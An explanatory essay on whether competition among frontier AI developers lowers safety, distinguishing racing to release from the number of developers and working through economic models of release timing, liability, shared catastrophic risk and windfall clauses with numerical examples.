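# Product competition and structural competition in AI: does racing to release lower safety?

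## Two kinds of competition and what counts as safety

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. In the United States, the main ones in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment, and they decide largely for themselves how long to test a new model before releasing it. People in AI policy commonly worry that competition reduces this testing. If every company expects its rivals to skip a month of safety work, each has a reason to do the same, and all of them may end up with less safety than they would jointly choose. This outcome is usually called a race to the bottom.

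The worry that competition lowers AI safety could refer to two kinds of competition, and the remedy depends on which one does the harm. Product competition is rivalry over who releases a product or model first and wins its users. Structural competition is the existence of several independent developers, however fast they release. If the rush to release lowers safety, a government could require a minimum testing period without reducing the number of companies. If the number of companies lowers safety, the remedy would be mergers or a single national project, which would have drawbacks of their own. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns of a "digital monoculture" that would leave the country less resilient to technological surprises.

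The two labels are not standard terms in economics, but the distinction behind them is old. Salvadori and Signorino's *Competition* (2012) traces how the meaning of the word changed. For Adam Smith and most economists of the following century, competition was rivalry in a race, in which sellers with too much stock undercut one another and buyers facing a shortage outbid one another. In work that began with Antoine-Augustin Cournot in 1838, it came to mean a market structure, described by features such as the number and size of the firms and the barriers to entry. At the extreme, the structural meaning excludes the older one. A perfectly competitive market has many firms, but they do not compete in Smith's sense, because each is too small to move the price and so has no reason to undercut the others.

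Adam Smith thought that numbers and rivalry went together. Two grocers in a town would sell more cheaply than one, and twenty more cheaply still, partly because twenty would find it harder to agree on a high price. Industrial economists later built a similar link into the structure–conduct–performance paradigm, in which the structure of a market shapes what firms do, and what firms do shapes the results. The number of AI developers may therefore affect how fast they release. In theory, though, the number of firms and the strength of their rivalry can vary independently, and whether they do in AI is an empirical question.

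### The number of developers and the prize for being first

A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit a company keeps because it released earlier. It can be weak or strong in any industry, regardless of how many firms there are.

| | Weak reward for being first | Strong reward for being first |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | A US electric utility that runs a nuclear plant and has little or no local competition | US frontier AI in early 2026, when it looked like a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic |
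| **Many developers** | Passenger airlines of the same type in one region | US frontier AI by mid-2026, with five credible developers |

A utility gains little by starting a reactor a month before a utility two states away. US nuclear operators also have an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite it as one of the more successful cases of self-regulation. There are far more airlines than nuclear operators, and safety is arguably the most important quality airlines sell. Yet they rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, and Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, adds that peer airlines usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Neither case proves that firms are careful when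 there is little reward for speed, since government regulators also oversee both industries.

The number of credible competitors in frontier AI grew within weeks. *The Warring States Period*, a mid-2026 forum post written for investors, describes an apparent two-company race that ended when SpaceX released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. With Alphabet, Google's parent company, about to launch its next model, the post counts five credible players in the United States alone, which is still few compared with the airline industry. The prize for being first presumably stayed about the same in those weeks.

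The size of that prize is disputed, and frontier AI may belong in the other category. Askell and colleagues list the usual sources of a first-mover advantage: patents and secrets, users' switching costs, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also list advantages of coming second, such as free use of the leader's research and a clearer view of the market and the rules, and concede that these often outweigh the advantages of being first. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a lead is short. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, counted three frontier companies, perhaps a fourth, followed by many developers whose models match the frontier of about six months earlier at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that several corporate technology leaders said their teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model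 so that they could switch.

A company with a six-month lead loses less from one late release. But to stay in front, it has to keep winning, in what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race. Their argument about safety requires only that the leader get a moderate advantage in each round.

### Racing without releasing anything

A capability race is a competition to build the most capable system, including systems a company uses only internally. It can continue without a product launch. AI models help with AI research, so a company may gain a great deal from a stronger model it never releases.

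Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race of this kind. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on capability and research on safety. A lab's final payoff depends on when it reaches a very advanced level of AI, compared with its rivals, and on whether a catastrophe happens on the way. Serving customers adds nothing to that payoff, yet the labs still race hard. Talk of "the AI race" tends to hide a tension between product competition and the capability race. In the model, the three uses draw on the same chips, so a company that uses more computing power to win users has less for building a stronger model. The two kinds of competition could therefore conflict for a time, even if revenue from users pays for the next round of chips.

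Release dates are an incomplete measure of racing. A company that holds a model back for three months of testing looks slow from outside, but it may be using that model to build the next one.

### Safety that customers can see

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and calendar time that a developer devotes to finding and reducing the harms its system could cause. Some of those harms fall on the customer. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, wants one that does not invent account balances, so companies competing for such customers have a reason to invest in preventing these failures.

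Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model and several rival firms build services on it. The running example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Each agency bears the losses from its own accidents, through damaged reputation or fines. More safety training lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from the others. This competition raises safety, and the agencies generally end up investing more in it than would maximise their joint profit. The model provider, however, receives only part of the value that its safety work creates for the agencies, so it may invest too little. Tsoy limits the result to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

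Other harms fall on people who are neither the company nor its customers. Economists call a cost or benefit to such third parties an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, gives the example of a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. Competition for users does not correct this harm, because the user gets what they asked for and the harm falls on the person pictured. A more permissive company may even gain users. The report also notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

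Much real safety work falls between these extremes. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault that endangered the people inside as well as pedestrians and other drivers. Drivers want good brakes, so pedestrians are largely protected too. But when the two kinds of safety diverge, a developer can improve the safety that customers notice and leave the public worse off. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "dangerous valley", where extra work makes a system reliable enough for its developer to profit from deploying it, when it would otherwise have been held back, but the risk to everyone else is still too high for deployment to be worthwhile overall.

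### Does competition only hurt bystanders?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Allan Dafoe argued in *AI governance* (2020) that a high-stakes race makes all parties more willing to cut corners on safety. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an online discussion of one of his essays, a commenter suggested that externalities explain all the harm from competition, which would disappear if each company bore all the losses from its own accidents.

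The commenter accepted the conclusion for AI but rejected the reason. Makers of cars and baby products advertise their safety, and buyers pay extra for it. The commenter argued that when competition does reduce safety, it is typically because customers think the extra protection is not worth the price. When others in the thread brought up how slowly cars got seat belts, one reply quoted a figure that only 2 percent of Ford buyers had taken the $27 seat-belt option. On the commenter's view, AI is different because an unsafe system endangers third parties. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, its safety would not be a big problem.

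Dafoe answered that the two of them were using the word "safety" differently. He meant the safety of the developer and perhaps the world, and in particular whatever part of it does *not* help a company win. Companies will take care of the part that does help them win anyway. He described competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a company's chance of winning rises when it puts a little more into winning. The slope is flat in a lottery, and for a company so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when two companies are nearly tied, and then each will give up other things it values, including its own safety.

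An invented example shows how this works without bystanders. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, each with an even chance, so each can expect 50. Skipping a final month of tests raises a company's chance to 70 percent if the other does not skip, but it also brings a 10 percent risk that the company's system fails and it loses any winnings. A company that skips alone can expect 63, and its rival can expect 30. If both skip, their chances are even again and each can expect 45. Each company can therefore expect more by skipping, whatever its rival does, but when both skip, both can expect less than if neither had.

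Dafoe added that a race itself creates an externality, because whatever raises one company's chance of winning lowers another's. He and the commenter both trace the problem to harm that a company does to others, but Dafoe notes that those others may be only its rivals. A law that made developers pay for all the damage they do to the public would therefore solve the commenter's problem but not Dafoe's.

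Gan tries to measure separately the contest for the prize and the share of the danger that each lab's speed pushes onto the rest of the industry. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule. If the chance is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. The result depends on which part is removed first; averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the first case and 44 percent in the second. These figures favour Dafoe, but the contest part is a remainder. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finds that impatience and the shared danger cannot explain so high a share, and assigns the rest to the contest. The contest part is therefore an inference about how much labs must care about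 winning if they do race this fast, not a measurement of how much they care.

### What normally holds safety up

Many industries reward speed without a collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, use the drug industry as their example. They argue that customers, liability law and regulation together raise the "bottom" of any race to a level that most people accept. They then ask whether these forces would have the same effect in AI.

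Customers can reward safety only if they can judge it. Few buyers can inspect a complex model, and even its developers struggle to explain its answers. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor method if a failure is catastrophic. Developers' ignorance can also make them overconfident, and an overconfident company will underinvest in safety even when it would bear the loss itself.

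Liability works when a victim can trace a harm to a company that can pay. Some harms from AI are too diffuse for that, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and others could fall on future generations, who cannot sue. Still others could exceed what any company or insurer can cover. Because a company can lose no more than everything it owns, liability gives it little extra reason to prevent an enormous disaster rather than a large one.

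Regulation requires officials who understand the technology and can keep up with it, and companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules. This is the most dated part of the paper, because hardly any laws were aimed at AI in 2019.

Where these forces are weak, the paper treats safety as a problem of collective action. Let $p$ be the chance, in one company's estimate, that its rival keeps up an acceptable level of safety. Let $a$ be the company's payoff if both keep it up, $b$ if it does so alone, $c$ if it cuts safety while the rival does not, and $d$ if both cut. The company keeps up its safety if

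$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

In the invented example above, $a$ is 50, $b$ is 30, $c$ is 63 and $d$ is 45, so the condition fails for every value of $p$. Trust alone would not help those two companies. A fine of 16 for skipping the tests would help, because it lowers $c$ to 47 and $d$ to 29, and being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The companies would still compete with each other under the fine.

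Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage and companies care only about profit. They do not believe the assumption about profit.

### Three claims to test

The view that the problem is product competition, not structural competition, consists of three claims, and evidence for one does not settle whether the others are true.

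1. Racing to release lowers safety investment. The reasoning above makes this plausible for harms to outsiders and for risks that companies run in order to win. It is much less plausible for failures that customers notice and punish.
2. The number of developers does not lower safety investment by itself. Gan's model points the other way, since each lab in it races harder as more labs join. On the other side, Askell and colleagues expect that a company able to shut out all future rivals would feel less market pressure to develop responsibly, though still some.
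3. It is possible to slow the race and keep the companies separate. Askell and colleagues think so in principle: firms that agree not to compete by cutting safety can go on competing in research. The difficulty is that a firm which keeps such an agreement has to trust rivals whose safety work it mostly cannot see.

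## Economic models of when to release

A rush to release cuts safety investment most directly by shortening the time a company spends testing a finished AI system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when companies would give up that time. In their two-period model, one or two companies each have a finished system that may be unsafe, and each decides whether to release it in the first period or spend that period testing it.

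### One company with no rival

Let $\lambda$ be the chance that the system is unsafe. A safe system earns the company a profit of 1 in each period on the market. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it goes on sale, and the company pays a liability of $L$. It then withdraws the system, so it pays only once. The weight $\delta$ says how much the second period counts relative to the first. A company that releases at once can expect

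$$(1-\lambda)(1+\delta) - \lambda L.$$

If the company waits, it uses the first period for testing. The test never condemns a safe system, and it detects an unsafe one with probability $\beta$. The company releases in the second period unless the test has found a problem, so waiting is worth

$$\delta\,[(1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\beta)L],$$

or zero if that figure is negative. When both options are profitable, subtracting one from the other shows that the company releases at once if

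$$(1-\lambda) - \lambda L + \delta\lambda(1-\beta)L > 0.$$

The first two terms are the expected result of one period on the market without testing. The last term favours early release because some unsafe systems pass the test and do damage in the second period, by which time a company that released early would have discovered the problem and withdrawn the system.

Suppose the system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 4, the two periods count equally ($\delta = 1$) and the test detects 90 percent of unsafe systems. Releasing at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.20. Testing first is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.58, so the company tests. A clean result lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 30 percent to about 4 percent. With the same test and liability, the company would release without testing only if the initial risk were below about 22 percent, and would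 never release if it were above about 71 percent.

Even a company with no competitors will skip testing if the available tests are bad enough. If $\beta$ is below $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which is one half when the periods count equally, the company either releases the product at once or drops it.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose a second company has a system with the same chance of being unsafe. Two further numbers matter.

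The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. The risks are independent when $\rho$ is 0, and the systems are always both safe or both unsafe when it is 1. Choi and colleagues expect a positive correlation because developers adapt many AI systems from a few underlying models and use similar methods, but how similarly real systems fail is an empirical question. With $\rho = 0.8$ in the example, the chance that both systems are safe is 66 percent, that both are unsafe 26 percent, and that only one is safe 8 percent. If the risks were independent, these figures would be 49, 9 and 42 percent.

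The first-mover share $k$ is the part of the market that a company keeps if it releases a safe system first and its rival enters a period later. It lies between 0.5 and 1, and the example sets it at 0.9, which leaves the latecomer a tenth of the market. Companies that enter in the same period split the market equally, and each pays half the liability if their systems prove unsafe, because accident costs in the model are proportional to market share. Everyone can see whether a released system turned out to be safe, but each company's test results stay private.

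Working through the possible cases gives each company's expected profit:

| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests first** | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| **Company releases at once** | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The 0.12 in the bottom right is the average of three cases, weighted by probability. If both systems are safe (probability 0.658), the company earns half the market for two periods, for a total of 1. If only its own is safe (0.042), it earns half the market in the first period and all of it in the second, for a total of 1.5. If its own is unsafe (0.3), it loses 2.

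Both companies do better if both test first. But both testing and both rushing are equilibria, in which neither company could gain by changing its decision alone.

### How fear of a rival can start a race

In this example, a company does best by doing what its rival does. If the rival tests, the company's payoff is 0.26 from testing and 0.13 from rushing. If the rival rushes, its payoff is 0.06 from testing and 0.12 from rushing. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both rush, a race driven by "fear of missing out".

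Fear of a rival's early release encourages a company to rush mainly by lowering the value of testing. If the rival releases early, testing is worth three quarters less, because the company will probably be left with a tenth of the market. Rushing is worth about as much as before, because a company that shares the first period with a rival loses half the customers but also half the expected accident costs. Both companies may therefore rush even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

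A company that maximises its expected profit will rush only if it thinks its rival is more than about 69 percent likely to rush. A believable promise to wait would therefore be enough to prevent a rush, since neither company would want to rush if it expected the other to wait.

Promises to test no longer lead both companies to test if the systems are a little safer. If the systems have a 25 percent chance of being unsafe and everything else stays the same, a company earns 0.43 by releasing while its rival tests, but 0.30 if both test. If its rival rushes, it earns 0.27 by rushing and 0.07 by testing. Each company therefore earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 0.27 instead of 0.30. A single company facing the same risk would test first.

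With these settings, the two companies together would prefer to test once the risk passes about 23 percent. Between about 23 and 27 percent, rushing is the only equilibrium. Between about 27 and 32 percent, either rushing or testing is possible, and above that both companies test. The race is therefore confined to a middle range of risk, where early release is worse for the two companies together but the prize for being first can still make up for the risk.

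Better tests do not necessarily end the race. Write $E = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L$ for the expected result of one untested period, and $\mu$ for the chance that both systems are safe. If the test is perfect and $E$ is negative, the companies' joint profit is always highest when neither releases early. Even so, each company rushes regardless of its rival if

$$\delta\mu\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) > |E|,$$

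and a fear-driven race is possible if the left side lies between half of $|E|$ and $|E|$. In the 30 percent example, the left side is 0.26 and $|E|$ is 0.5, so a fear-driven race remains possible. The perfect test would raise the reward for waiting together to 0.37 each, but two companies that expect each other to rush would still earn 0.12.

Under the formula, similar systems also make a race more likely. The more similar they are, the greater the chance that both will prove safe and compete for the same customers in the second period, and a head start is worth most in that case. If the risks in the example were independent and the test again caught 90 percent of unsafe systems, a company facing a rushing rival would earn slightly more by testing (0.215) than by rushing (0.205). There would be a good chance that the rival had failed and left it the whole market.

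### Where a first-mover advantage comes from

In the 30 percent example, a fear-driven race is possible only if the company that releases early keeps more than about 81 percent of the market. Whether that is realistic depends on what keeps users from switching.

Choi and colleagues describe how a developer can learn from users' prompts and corrections where its model fails, then train on them to improve the model, which attracts more users. They also note that an assistant that has learned a person's habits is a nuisance to replace. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that switching is harder for businesses that build products on someone else's model, because they get better at adapting that family of models and some of the skill is useless with a competitor's.

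Choi and colleagues also count the benefit of using better models to help build the next generation. This benefit is part of the capability race, since a company can get it without releasing anything.

ChatGPT's record suggests that moving first gives a large advantage that shrinks over time. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models that beat the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had far more users, which they attributed to its having moved first. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, June 2026) reported that users were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, although ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users. The American Bazaar gives market shares from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the end of May: 46 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT therefore had about 62 percent of the combined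 share of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is a crude proxy for $k$, because it also reflects differences in quality and was measured more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, but it is well below 81 percent.

Business users can be quicker to leave. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models, closed models handled about 80 percent of the traffic between May and September 2025, despite costing about six times as much as open ones. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers handled 23 percent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports both figures but cautions that they are not directly comparable, and use of the US models was still rising in absolute terms. Switching is also easiest on OpenRouter. A company that has built one provider's coding agent into its own systems must redo permissions, connections and tests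 before it can leave.

These figures measure the advantage of an established product. Releasing the next version a month before a rival probably brings a much smaller advantage, and that is what a developer risks losing if it extends its tests. But companies act on the advantage they expect. If two rivals both believe that the next release will decide who leads the market, they may race for an advantage that turns out not to exist.

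### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make companies too slow. If two systems are very similar, one company's release is a free safety test for the other.

Now suppose the risk is still 30 percent and the liability still 4, but the safety of the two systems is perfectly correlated, the test detects only 70 percent of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. A company that releases alone has an expected loss of 0.08, while its rival waits and earns an expected 0.28. If both release, each expects to earn 0.10, and if both wait and test, each expects to earn 0.04. Each company does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait, although each would earn more if both released.

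Part of the problem is that the two companies keep their test results private. Their systems have the same faults, but if one company finds a fault, the other may miss it and release anyway. If they pooled their results and released only when neither test found a fault, each could expect a payoff of about 0.30, far more than from early release. The model doesn't allow this, so its finding of too little early entry applies to companies that could coordinate their release dates but not share test results.

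To see how the problem changes with risk, Choi and colleagues set the liability equal to one period's profit and weight the periods equally. Liability in that case is much lighter than in the example above, so the thresholds are higher. Below a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, an untested release pays for itself even in a single period, and the companies have no joint reason to wait. Above that, for a first-mover share of 0.9, there are three regimes:

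- **Race to the bottom**, up to a risk of about 64 percent. Both companies may release early when they would earn more by both waiting.
- **Too little early entry**, from about 64 to 73 percent. Early release would raise joint profit, but one or both companies may hold back to learn from the other.
- **No distortion**, above about 73 percent. Early release is so dangerous that neither company wants it, whether they compete or coordinate.

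A smaller first-mover share shrinks the range in which a race to the bottom can occur. With a share of 0.6, the range ends at about 55 percent. Each regime is named for what can happen at some combinations of test quality and correlation, but many combinations in each regime cause no problem. The names are also based on the assumption that companies settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. Without that assumption, fear-driven races can break out even in the range labelled "too little early entry".

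"Too little" here means less than would maximize the companies' joint profit. When the harm to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, the public is better off if no company releases early. In that case, free-riding lowers the companies' joint profit without making anyone else less safe.

### Setting the liability

Companies bear only part of the harm from an accident, but they also receive only part of the benefit from a good product. Choi and colleagues derive a liability that balances the two. Let $D$ be the total harm that an unsafe system does to society and $C$ the benefit that consumers get from a safe one, over and above the company's profit of 1. A single company makes the choice that is best for society if

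$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}.$$

If consumers gain 1.5 and a catastrophe costs society 10, the right liability is 4, as in the example. The social value of each option, 0.50 for releasing at once and 1.45 for testing first, is then exactly 2.5 times its value to the company, so the company and the public rank the options the same way. A company liable for the full 10 would be too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but collect less than half of the benefit.

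The rule does not stop the race. With two companies and liability set at 4, the public is better off if both test than if both rush (1.31 versus 0.61). Both rushing is still an equilibrium, because the rule aligns society's interest with the companies' *joint* profit, while each company maximizes its own. Dafoe objected to relying on liability because a race harms rivals as well as bystanders, and that objection holds here even though the law charges companies the right amount for harm to bystanders.

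A larger penalty could end the race. In the 30 percent example, a liability just above 4.4 is enough to make testing the better response to a rival that rushes. But that liability would make a company without rivals slightly too cautious in other cases, and a regulator would need to know the risk, the test quality and the first-mover share to set it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes equal to the expected harm do not achieve the best outcome when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and regulators cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system.

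A rule of that kind would address fear directly, because a company that knows its rival must also run a trial has no reason to rush to beat it. Choi and colleagues also see a case for rules based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act. They would like to reduce first-mover advantages and the similarity of systems, for instance through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and through computing power for academic researchers, but they doubt that governments can change these things enough.

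### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. Without withdrawal, the single company in the first example would pay the liability in both periods, and releasing at once would be worth −1.0 instead of 0.20. No company in the model would then want to rush. This result offers little reassurance in practice, because withdrawing a product cannot stop some catastrophes and a company can lose no more than it owns. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with support for open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off downloaded copies as it can a model running on its own servers.

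Splitting the liability by market share matters almost as much. The split makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since a company with half the market gives that advice to half as many customers. It makes less sense for a system that helps one user build a weapon. If each company with an unsafe system had to pay the full 4 regardless of its market share, then in the 30 percent example both companies would lose 0.48 by rushing together, and the fear-driven race would disappear.

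The model also assumes that the companies are identical. Real developers differ in their lead, their finances and their attitude to risk, and a company that cares more about safety than profit might wait even when the model predicts that it will rush. Choi and colleagues acknowledge these differences but leave them out of the model.

The main model also leaves out price competition. An appendix adds a slight fall in profit per customer when two companies sell at the same time. In the cases studied, this widens the range for an ordinary race to the bottom and narrows parts of the range for a fear-driven one. Both effects appear in the example if the fall is 10 percent. At a 30 percent risk, rushing is no longer an equilibrium. At a 25 percent risk, both companies still rush and give up more than before by doing so, since each earns 0.20 instead of the 0.27 it would earn if both tested.

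Finally, the model treats the quality of the test as fixed. It includes the calendar time spent on safety but not the money, staff or computing power, as Choi and colleagues point out. Tsoy models that spending but not the release date. The value of delay also depends on how a company uses it. In Gan's scenario of racing labs, an extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent because safety research continues in the meantime. If the labs learned little from that research, slower progress could even add danger, because they would spend longer with systems they do not know how to make safe.

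A company can also release a system to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer whose system could help both hackers and the people who defend against them. Defenders need more time than attackers because they must build and test a repair, while an attacker only has to work out how to exploit the flaw. Giving defenders the system first lets them catch up. When the economic model is fitted to estimates for successive frontier systems, early access for defenders is the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases. Language models helped produce those estimates. A staged release like this might let a company get some of the reward for being first while delaying the most dangerous uses.

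### Racing when the companies can respond

In Choi and colleagues' model, each company has only one chance to release early, so a company that waits cannot punish a rival that releases early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change how fast they develop their systems at any moment. Each company earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's improves. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top development speed. Whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

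Here too, the companies race when risk is low. When it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which a company that is ahead stops to let safety research or its rival catch up. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the disaster rate is constant whenever the leading system is ahead of safety research, two companies that are level earn more by pacing than by racing forever only when that rate exceeds the extra profit growth from going at full speed. For example, if full speed raises both companies' profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves half as fast, pacing lowers profit growth by 10 percentage points, so it is better for both once the disaster rate passes 10 percent a year.

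Racing can persist above that point because the danger depends on the most advanced system. If two companies are equally advanced and one is going at full speed, the other cannot make the world safer by slowing down; it only loses ground. This resembles the fear-driven race, although here an accident by one company ruins both. The threat of future racing can give each company a reason to hold back now. But Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a new capability stays secret until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

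### Two companies that race and two that do not

The example with a 25 percent risk shows most clearly how product competition can change while structural competition stays the same. There are two companies throughout, with the same systems, tests and liability. If the first mover keeps less than about 61 percent of the market, both test. Between 61 and 73 percent, they may test or rush, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 73 percent, both rush. So having a rival is not enough to cause a race, and a government could in principle stop one by weakening the reward for being first, without merging the companies.

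A merger would also stop the race. At the same 25 percent risk, a single company earns 0.65 by testing and 0.50 by releasing at once, so it tests. In this model, companies race only if they have a rival and the prize for beating it is large enough. The model covers only two companies, and Gan's result that labs race harder as more of them join suggests that a race among more companies may be harder to stop.

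## Economic models of how many developers there are

In Choi and colleagues' model, the two companies stop racing if the prize for being first is small enough. An invented example, not a published result, illustrates what changes with more than two companies.

Suppose $N$ labs have equal budgets. Each spends a fraction $x$ of its budget on speed and the rest, $1-x$, on safety. To keep the arithmetic simple, $x$ is also the chance that the lab's system causes a disaster, which would cost the lab its profit. All the labs split a fraction $\theta$ of the prize equally, whatever order they finish in. They compete for the remainder, and a lab's expected share of it equals its share of the industry's total speed. Lab $i$ can therefore expect

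$$(1-x_i)\left[\frac{\theta}{N}+(1-\theta)\frac{x_i}{x_1+\dots+x_N}\right].$$

If a rival's disaster would ruin this lab too, its expected profit is lower, but its best choice is the same, because it has no control over the rival's risk. In equilibrium, each lab chooses

$$x=\frac{a}{1+a},\qquad a=(1-\theta)\,\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The table gives each lab's spending on speed and, in brackets, the chance of at least one disaster if every lab deploys its system and failures are independent.

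| | Labs compete for the whole prize | Labs share three quarters of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Two labs** | 33% (56%) | 11% (21%) |
| **Five labs** | 44% (95%) | 17% (60%) |

When five labs share most of the prize, each is half as reckless as each of two labs competing for all of it. The public is still slightly worse off with five labs, because five systems could fail instead of two. The five labs would have to share about 78 percent of the prize to bring the overall risk down to 56 percent.

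This disadvantage of having more labs disappears if only the winner deploys a system, or if the systems always fail together. The chance of a disaster is then $x$, which is 33 percent with the two labs and 17 percent with the five. So the number of labs can affect both how each lab behaves and how many separate chances there are for something to go wrong.

### Enmity and the size of the lead

In an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and adds a way to share the prize.

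Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that no disaster happens. "Enmity", written $e$, is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so at $e = 0.4$ a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad.

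Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can catch up by choosing $s-\Delta$. It values winning this way at $s-\Delta$ and losing at $(1-e)s$. The leader can therefore raise safety to $s=\Delta/e$, where these values are equal, before the second team would rather catch up than lose. If the lead is larger than $e$, the leader can choose full safety.

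More teams make the race more dangerous because they leave a smaller average gap between the best two, $\mu/(n+1)$ with $n$ teams. When $\mu$ is no larger than $e$, the average risk of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, the risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42 and 67 percent, so five teams at half enmity are about as dangerous as two at full enmity.

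Bova and colleagues would lower enmity with a "windfall clause", under which every firm promises to give away a fraction $\tau$ of any enormous profits from AI. Losing matters less if much of the winner's profit will go to causes that the losers also value. If firms value the donations as highly as their own profits, the clause multiplies enmity by $1-\tau$, so a pledge of half the profits halves it. If they value the donations no more than they value a disaster, the clause has no effect.

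A large lead can also make a race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one lab brings the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, because its rivals cannot keep up and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk. The large subsidy works by giving one lab most of the advantages of a monopoly, even though the number of labs is nominally unchanged.

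### Dividing one pool of resources

When a new lab enters the industry, it may have to take researchers, chips and investment from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total, the industry puts more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

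In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, AGI is so dangerous that its expected value is negative even for the firm that achieves it, but firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, published Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

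In an example with invented numbers, the firm that builds AGI gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 150 if there is one. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent whoever wins, the winner can expect −25 and a loser −75. Each firm would rather win than lose, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about a race between two actors. Both suffer the harm from a failure whoever causes it, so that harm cancels out of each one's decision. This result depends on the firms being about equally dangerous. If a firm's own system had an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's stayed at 50 percent, the firm could expect −100 from winning and −75 from losing, so it would rather let its rival win.

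Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, and more dangerous if the market is above it. The likely reason is that a firm with few rivals expects success to be valuable, so it spends some of the extra resources on protecting that value. In a crowded market, success is worth less than nothing on average, and a firm uses extra resources mostly to avoid being beaten. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

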